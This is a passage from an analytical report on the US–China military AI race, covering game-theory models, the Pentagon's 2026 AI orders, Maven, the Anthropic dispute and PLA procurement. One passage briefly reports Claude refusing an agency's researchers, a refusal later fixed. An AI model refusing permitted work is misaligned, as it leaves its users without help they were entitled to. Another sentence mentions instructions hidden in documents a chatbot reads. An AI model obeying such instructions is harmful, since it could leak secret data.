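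They also argue that drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers punish careless firms. The United States and China have no regulator above them. But they deal with each other repeatedly, and a state that expects retaliation next year has less to gain from cheating this year, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

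Governments can also misjudge which game they are in. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning that neither might. Hegseth's memorandum likewise weighs moving fast against moving slowly without considering whether China might slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing brings dangers of its own and makes the rival more likely to race.

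### Models and an experiment from 2026

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. In the model, racing carries a fixed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. Both pause, even without an agreement, if losing control of the AI would be bad enough. There are two cases between these extremes: a stag hunt, in which both would pause if each trusted the other, and a lopsided case, in which the leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it.

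Close rivals are the dangerous ones here too, and the best American and Chinese models have similar chat ratings. But the outcome depends heavily on how bad the two governments think losing control would be, which nobody can measure. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

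In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the equilibria they study (pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy), the firms always race when the risk is low, and the leader matches the pace of safety research when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen.

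Racing can be more profitable than pacing even when the risk of disaster is not very low. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, but by 5 per cent when both slow to the pace of safety research, which moves at half their top speed. Both firms then do better by racing until the risk of disaster reaches about 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the firms in the model care only about profit, and a government that counted its citizens' lives would presumably stop racing at a lower risk.

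They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge is dangerous because teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only intensify the contest. Firms that keep watching each other can respond to cheating, which makes restraint worthwhile. States compete over decades, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether they could agree to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself encourages secrecy, which would make such an agreement harder to reach.

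There is less evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between "safe" and "unsafe" development over at least five rounds. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

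The experiment did not support the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a 90 per cent maximum were no more careful than people facing 60 per cent, and a test of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices. Searching the data afterwards, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent had done so. There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's corner-cutting, but it tested 338 individuals rather than defence ministries, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

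### Telling rivalry from domestic pressure

Rising military budgets in two states are not enough to show that each is reacting to the other. Richardson saw support for his model in the rapid growth of the European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914. But Smith explains that two countries' spending can follow the same pattern for purely internal reasons, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the companies that supply them), or because both are reacting to a third country. Better evidence would be one state's budget repeatedly changing after the other's, by a predictable amount, after accounting for economic growth.

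Such evidence is scarce. According to Smith, most surveys of the research find little sign of stable Richardson-type equations in spending data. India and Pakistan were a partial exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Estimates also change with the choice of exchange rate, period and control variables, so a researcher who tries enough versions can usually find one that fits.

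The three states do not seem to set their total military spending in close response to one another either. China's spending rose in 2025 while America's fell, and it kept rising through the American cuts of the early 2010s. It has stayed a little under 2 per cent of GDP for more than a decade, which suggests that it mostly follows the size of the economy. The South Korean government's stated reasons for adopting AI have little to do with China.

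The US missile build-up of the 1960s continued after the missile gap that had justified it was gone. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon now benefit when officials believe there is a race. Jervis warned that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes restraint especially hard, even for states that are satisfied with the status quo.

Military spending that rises for domestic reasons can still provoke a reaction abroad. In the stable example above, suppose that A's grievance term doubles from 1 to 2 for reasons unrelated to B. A settles at about 8.1 instead of 5, and B rises to about 6.9 with no domestic change of its own. Similarly, even if American industry sets the Pentagon's pace, the resulting spending could push up China's. Domestic politics and economic growth probably explain more of the change in total budgets than AI rivalry does. Rivalry probably matters more for the AI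 part of those budgets, since Beijing and Washington both cite foreign military advances as a reason to hurry, but the figures are too recent and incomplete to measure how much more.

The clearest sign that rivalry was reducing safety testing would be officials citing a rival's progress to justify a waiver or a shortened trial, or putting a system into service with known faults because the other side had fielded one. The Pentagon cut its testing staff in 2025, but from outside, a cut made to save money looks the same as one made to beat China. One way to tell them apart is to compare which systems lose testing. Rivalry is the better explanation if testing shrinks mainly for systems that have a Chinese counterpart, while a general dislike of bureaucracy is more likely if payroll software and targeting software lose the same share. The PLA publishes so little about its trials that outsiders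 could hardly run the same check on China.

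## How the United States military adopts AI

A commercial AI model reaches an American soldier in four steps. The company agrees on contract terms with the Pentagon, security officials approve the model for a military network, engineers connect it to military data, and testers or users find out whether it works. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to speed up all four steps. By autumn, buying was much faster, but security approval was still slow and the Pentagon's central testing office had lost about half its staff.

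### The January 2026 orders

The Department of War memorandum sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader who reports progress every month, and the intended users of its results had to give a first demonstration by 9 July 2026.

| Project | What the memorandum asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with and against AI |
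| Agent Network | AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) that help run battles, from planning to the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster development of combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that relies less on fixed deployments and more on changing pressure |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million staff, at every level of secrecy |
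| Enterprise Agents | A method for building AI agents for office work |

Other orders apply to the whole department. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs most of this work, must arrange with suppliers to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat a company's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion. Under the "data decrees", every service and agency had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. The office can order the release of any of that data to a user with a security clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal.

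The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly. It can waive non-statutory rules and passes other obstacles to more senior officials. The memorandum lists security approval, testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Hegseth said in a speech that the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He also redefined "responsible AI" to mean truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law.

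Contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use" by 8 July 2026. Together with the new definition, this requirement means that a supplier's terms of service no longer limit how the military uses a model, and only the law and the department's own rules do.

The memorandum also calls for figures on how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, but not for error rates. It ties future funding mainly to usage and mission impact. A project leader who wants more money next year therefore has a clear reason to raise usage and a weaker one to look for mistakes.

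### Why 30 days is hard to meet

Before software can run on a military network, a senior official must accept the security risk by signing an authority to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's study of how the services buy AI, found that getting this approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army has an extra problem because approval for its office network doesn't cover disconnected computers in the field.

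Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that choosing a supplier now takes days instead of months, but that the whole path from a call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Most of the delay comes after a supplier is chosen, so faster buying alone can't shorten it much.

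Two chatbots each took about seven months to go from announcement to availability, which gives a rough idea of the delay. In January Hegseth said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil that month. In February the department announced a partnership to add OpenAI's ChatGPT. In late April DefenseScoop (2026) still described both as plans. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they arrived around the beginning of September. Updating a model from a supplier that the department already uses should be quicker, so these cases don't show that the 30-day rule always fails.

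Careful checks on models make sense because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that a chatbot reads, or tamper with the model file, and a model with access to secret data could then leak that data. Courtney objects that each service repeats the checks. He wants a standing procedure under which one service normally accepts another's approval, whereas the Barrier Removal Board deals with delays one at a time, after they occur.

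Data causes delays even when its owners agree to share it. The Army can't use a Navy model trained on sonar recordings until it retrains the model, and Army data may have different labels, formats and access rules. The decrees can help engineers find data, but they can't make the services label it the same way. The department's testing manual also requires government testers to use data that the contractor did not train on, so testers often have to reformat their own data first.

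### What the projects had delivered by July 2026

GenAI.mil has gone furthest, although it opened a month before the memorandum. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported one million users after two months, and the department put the number at over 1.6 million in late June. In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, which would be about two thirds of the three million people with access.

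*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the June total for GenAI.mil as 1.5 million "daily users". That is very unlikely if 1.6 million people had ever opened the site by the end of that month. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) said only that 1.5 million people were using it.

Use was also light. The department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. If that means 20 to 100 million, each user wrote about 12 to 60 prompts on average, or at most two or three a week. Some staff surely used the tools every day, and others probably tried them once. The number of users is not evidence for or against the department's claim that the tools cut many tasks from months to days.

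In a Swarm Forge test in January, before the deadline, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a business network for military contractors. A second event was due there in June, and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the department had chosen 25 companies for it. The January event was an early test of the equipment, and because the tanks couldn't move or shoot back, it gives little evidence of how the drones would perform in battle.

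Agent Network started later. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the department was still inviting companies to take part in May, and described GenAI.mil as the only one of the seven projects that had been rolled out. ExecutiveGov reported the launch of Agent Network in the summer. The department has said much less publicly about Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant and Enterprise Agents, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the deadline.

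### How the Maven Smart System works

Maven combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Maven's image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels.

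In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks one of the marked targets. The program proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses a weapon, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. A real strike also normally involves a commander's approval and a lawyer's advice.

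Language models let users ask questions about the map in plain English. They can also summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir supplied these functions through Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Operators decide whether a label is right, whether to attack and which weapon to use, but the software determines what they see first. An operator can reject a box around a fuel tanker mislabeled as a launcher, but if the software misses a real launcher, no box appears. An operator in a hurry will probably also choose the weapon at the top of the list most of the time.

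AI may also reduce the number of people checking for mistakes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CSIS. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller cut in staff would remove many of the people who might notice an error. 3DTested, a technology site, quotes Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that analyses satellite images for the US military, as saying that from June 2026 Maven would send commanders some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". He was talking about intelligence reports, not orders to fire.

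In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the budget. Every US combatant command now uses it. Stanley told the September conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that his office was adding data on munitions stocks, supplies and budgets. This consolidation makes the department more efficient, but a fault in one program or a dispute with one supplier could affect more of its work.

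### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace those limits with "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The change would have loosened the limits because US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it lets government agencies buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

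Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the company's limits on military use differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a November interview in which Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions and reduced them to two conditions. Michael may have been referring to the earlier terms.

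On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a step the government normally takes against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The declarations allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of the work that other companies do for it, as well as its own purchases.

The Pentagon went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. According to ChinaTechNews, several of the largest defence contractors received a letter in mid-July giving them until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems for the Air Force. About a month later, officials told them they didn't have to do so immediately, though that could change depending on the court cases. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was testing Anthropic's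 Mythos model for finding weaknesses in American and foreign networks.

The continued use doesn't prove that the Pentagon invented the risk, because replacing a model on a classified network takes months. Michael admitted in the spring that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and promised that it never would again. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

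On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. She found that it went beyond the law it was based on, which covers the risk that an adversary might compromise a system, and that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw a risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company has no access to the model after deployment.

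The appeals court had limited evidence before it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the designation, but treated this as a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

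On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), in the legal journal *Lawfare*, argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

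The Pentagon's best argument is about control, since a commander can't renegotiate terms of service during an operation and voters can't remove a company's management as they can a government. Anthropic's reply is strongest on the remedy, since a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without stopping other firms from using the product. Michael answers that those firms build weapons, so a tool they can't use for weapons is a weak point in the supply chain. That is a better reason to keep Claude out of weapons work than to keep it out of a contractor's other Pentagon work.

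Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" changed the military's suppliers more than its policy. The Pentagon kept the demand and signed up Anthropic's competitors. Other companies may now hesitate to set limits of their own. Anthropic says refusing cost it billions of dollars in business, but investors still valued it at over $1 trillion when it went public in November.

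### The directive on autonomous weapons

If suppliers can't set limits, the department's own rules matter more. The main one is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area for a set time, knowing what it will attack there, could meet the standard.

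The directive relies mainly on review and testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stops or prompts its operator for instructions if it can't stay within the commander's limits. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including the Phalanx and similar guns when a person supervises them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

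The directive is a department rule, not a law, so a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although he must tell the defence committees within 30 days. The January memorandum ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI policy consistent with the memorandum. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive "non-statutory requirements", which seem to include the directive, though the directive's own waiver procedure may take precedence.

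The reviewers will probably have more work soon. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command created to use autonomous weapons will want more of them sooner, and it will see a slow review as another barrier.

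### Testing, Congress and money

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, has about half the staff it had before May 2025. Hegseth cut it that month to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked to reduce harm to civilians, according to a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, that 3DTested cites.

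The services run most of their own tests, so testing continues after the cut, but fewer independent people are left to check the results. The cut also came as the work grew harder. Unlike a missile, which stays the same after it passes its trials, an AI model that the supplier replaces every few months may behave differently each time. Retesting every new version within 30 days would take more testers or much more automated testing.

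The services don't accept each other's test results either. Courtney gives the example of a program that the Air Force has certified to predict aircraft engine failures. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, it would have to evaluate it from the beginning, because each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. He proposes a common standard, which would save time without making the evaluation less rigorous.

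Congress has pushed in the same direction. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the department to write a security policy for AI within 180 days, covering threats such as tampering and hidden instructions. It also required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for testing models, and to add AI to its compulsory cybersecurity training. These duties are law, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. RealClearDefense's *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'* shows lawmakers still struggling with the 2027 legislation in the autumn.

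Besides cybersecurity training, analysts who check Maven's labels need to know when the software tends to be wrong, and the number of users doesn't measure whether they do. The memorandum relies mainly on exercises to address this, and those that make no meaningful use of AI face a review that could reduce their funding. This gets people to practise with the software, but not necessarily to practise catching its mistakes.

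The total cost of the military's AI is hard to estimate because much of the software is paid for through the budgets of ships and aircraft. The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 went largely to vehicles, including about $9.4 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. For fiscal 2027 it requested $2.3 billion over five years for Maven, which every combatant command relies on, and a related network that links sensors to weapons, up from nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*. That is about $460 million a year, far less than the 2026 request for uncrewed aircraft and 0.03 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon requested for 2027.

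The larger sums are less certain, because $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion depends on a separate budget bill. In June, *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350B Reconciliation Request*, a newsletter article on defence buying, reported that key members of Congress were wavering. It predicted that without the bill, the Pentagon would have to choose between expensive weapons and cheap autonomous ones.

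The department also does not have a good record of tracking results. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In April 2025 it reported on the wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, of which Maven is now a core part. It found no framework to guide the work and no tracking of progress towards specific goals. It also found that the services duplicated each other's efforts and knew little of what others had learned from their experiments. Both audits predate the January memorandum, which requires monthly progress reports but leaves the department to judge its own results.

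## How China's military adopts AI

No public body audits the PLA's AI projects as the Government Accountability Office audits the Pentagon's, so outsiders study them through doctrine, purchasing notices, parades and articles by Chinese officers. These sources show fairly clearly what the PLA wants from AI and who sells it, but they are poor evidence of how much of the software works or how many units use it.

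### Doctrine and target dates

Chinese leaders describe military modernization as three successive stages: adopting machines (mechanization), networks (informationization), and AI (intelligentization). In practice the stages overlap, and China is pursuing all three at once under its current five-year plan.

Xi Jinping has set deadlines for China's military modernization as a whole. According to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026), he announced a "centennial military building goal" in October 2020 for 2027, the PLA's centenary. Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* gives the later targets, a modernized PLA by 2035 and "world-class" forces by 2049. None of these deadlines is specific to intelligentization, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether the PLA's AI work is late.

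*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains two ideas that intelligentized warfare builds on. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA tries to paralyse an enemy by striking the networks, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. In "multi-domain precision warfare", it uses AI to help find and hit those weak points.

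For example, the PLA might jam the satellite links that give a US carrier group the locations of Chinese missile launchers, instead of trying to sink every ship. The most important link could change from hour to hour, and staff would have to identify it by comparing satellite images, radio signals and ship movements as they came in. The PLA hopes AI will do this faster than people can.

### What PLA units ask for

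Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on those for command, intelligence and targeting. Most of the targeting requests concerned the finding, fixing and tracking stages of the kill chain, and a few concerned damage assessment. PLA units wanted software that combines data from several sensors to follow ships, recognises submarines in sonar recordings, and calculates satellites' orbits precisely enough to track and perhaps attack them. The United States is strong in ships, submarines and satellites, and all three would matter in a war over Taiwan.

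Other requests had less to do with fighting the United States. One was for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Another was for a library of faked video and audio, drawn from material in at least ten languages. A third was for software that translates Ukrainian, presumably to study the war in Ukraine.

Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months. This period is not directly comparable to the Pentagon's 18 months, because a Chinese contract may end with a prototype on a laboratory computer, while the American figure runs until the software is approved for a live military network. The small budgets also suggest that the projects were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything that worked, and they found no requests for major weapons, which the PLA presumably buys through closed channels.

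### Who supplies the technology

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state arms firms to make civilian goods. By contrast, military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi has expanded, mainly brings civilian technology and companies into military work. The government offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt their products, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but its goals have not changed much.

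McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and sorted the 338 that had won at least twice into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that report no state ownership. The table gives each group's share. The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate based on their total and average contract values and the proportion of their contracts that had no published price.

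| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Share of contracts | Share of published value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nontraditional vendors (243 firms) | 764 | 48% | 26% |
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26% | 63% |
| Research institutions (55) | 423 | 26% | 11% |

Private-looking firms won the most contracts, but state companies won the most money. The average state contract was worth about $747,000, over four times the average for either of the other groups. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, command systems and drone-swarm software, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. Among research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, won 114. Civilian universities such as Tsinghua also won contracts.

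"Nontraditional" firms can still have close ties to the state. The most successful firm in that group, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, whose work for the PLA included a translation system and a decision-support system. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company deeply involved in state surveillance, and iFlytek executives were behind its new owners. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, was founded by a former state aircraft designer and received large investments from two regional governments. It sold the PLA the TB-001, one of the first complete weapon systems known to have come from outside the state sector. The sale fits Beijing's aims for military-civil fusion well, but Tengden bears little resemblance to an American start-up.

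The number of award notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study reports this as a 16 per cent increase, but its own counts give 20 per cent. A gap in the data for early 2023 makes a longer comparison unreliable.

A larger problem is that the method covers only notices that the PLA chose to publish, so it misses secret contracts and most major weapons. About a quarter of the notices had no price. The rest add up to $535.5 million over two years, and in each year they came to less than 0.1 per cent of SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending. The shares in the table therefore describe only published contracts, and state firms probably have a larger share of the unpublished ones. The requests in the 2026 study are also no longer online, and CSET withheld citations to them because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading.

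### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

PLA buyers have turned quickly to Chinese open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents that asked for tools based on DeepSeek in roughly the six months to October 2025. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several requests from that year:

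- A unit in Anhui province wanted a range for cyber training, with DeepSeek and other models helping to generate attacks.
- Another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- A tender for software to command a group of uncrewed vehicles also specified DeepSeek.
- A PLA laboratory wanted to use a DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

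Most of these jobs are closer to what GenAI.mil does for American staff than to choosing targets. A language model can summarise reports about a ship, but recognising the ship in a radar image usually takes a different kind of software. The request for vehicle command is more serious, but there is no public evidence that anyone has delivered it.

DeepSeek cannot veto how a PLA unit uses an open-weight model once the unit has downloaded it, so the PLA avoids a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing models openly also helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite a shortage of chips, because other developers adopt and improve the models. Qwen alone has over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The drawback for the PLA is that American researchers can download the same models and look for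 inputs that make them fail.

### Displays and fielded units

The PLA displayed unmanned vehicles, drones and autonomous aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but parades are weak evidence of what an army can do because the equipment shown may be prototypes. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which it said one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. Viewers could not tell how much of the flight was scripted or how the swarm would cope if an enemy jammed its radio links.

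The PLA Rocket Force has flown Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. A remote pilot can fly such missions without much AI, so the flights are evidence that the drone is in service, but not that it is an autonomous weapon. PLA units have also asked for commercial robot dogs for surveillance, which they could simply buy.

One PLA tender sought a swarm system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This suggests that the PLA did not have enough such systems in 2023 or 2024, since armies seldom request equipment they already have. There is no firm public evidence that any Chinese unit has a swarm in regular service that selects and attacks targets by itself, though a secret unit may have one.

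### Chip controls and the H200 licences

US restrictions on chip sales to China, in place since 2022, can affect the PLA directly by keeping chips out of its laboratories, or indirectly by slowing the civilian companies whose models it uses.

The direct effect is probably small. The laboratory that wanted DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2025 asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from China. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt models of the size it wanted, and they fit into two servers, which a smuggler can move. The laboratory also asked for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's well-known model of that size is a retrained version of Llama, from the American company Meta, so the laboratory may have been asking for American software as well as American chips.

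McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. The requests show that some units want American chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. The requests do not show how many chips arrived, and many other PLA tenders require domestic technology.

The controls affect the PLA more indirectly, through the companies that supply its language models. These companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips, which are much harder to smuggle than sixteen. If the controls set DeepSeek back by a year, they also set back the units that rely on it. They matter much less for a drone's image-recognition software, which can run on a cheap chip.

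In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. By the measure used in US export rules, the H200 has more than six times the computing performance of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Even if the licences excluded military customers, the PLA could still benefit, because a civilian laboratory could train a model on the chips and publish it for the PLA to download. Supporters of the sales argue that a ban pushes Chinese firms towards Huawei's chips and ends American influence over those firms.

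Licensed sales seem to have had little effect by the summer of 2026. Beijing had issued guidance to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips. In August, HotHardware reported that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre revenue from China. Companies make such forecasts cautiously, so some H200s may have reached China.

### Weaknesses that Chinese officers admit

Chinese military writers are often more critical of the PLA than foreigners expect. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers thought AI gave China a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but they worried about collecting and sharing military data, testing, and whether commanders could trust machines whose reasoning they could not follow.

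The PLA is short of combat data partly because China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. American engineers could train Maven on years of drone video from real operations, while the PLA has to rely much more on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. A program trained on exercises learns how Chinese soldiers behave when they play Americans, so it may perform well in later exercises but badly against real US forces.

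Chinese commentators call the habits of an army that has not fought for decades "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with American, Japanese, Indian, Taiwanese and other officers about their encounters with Chinese forces. Officers can see how well a Chinese crew flies or handles a ship in such encounters, but they rarely see the software in the command post.

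PLA newspapers use the slogan "five incapables" to criticize officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers makes decision-support systems especially attractive to the PLA. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the software's assessment is wrong, so trusting machines too much could become as serious a problem as trusting them too little.

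### Purges and centralized command

Xi has removed much of the PLA's senior leadership. CSIS researchers have tracked more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals whom he has purged or apparently purged, many in corruption cases involving the Rocket Force and weapons buying. In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, under investigation. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, concluded in its 2026 annual report that the purges had concentrated military authority to a degree not seen in China since Mao Zedong. It also concluded that the PLA was still making steady progress towards readiness for an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 (Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*).

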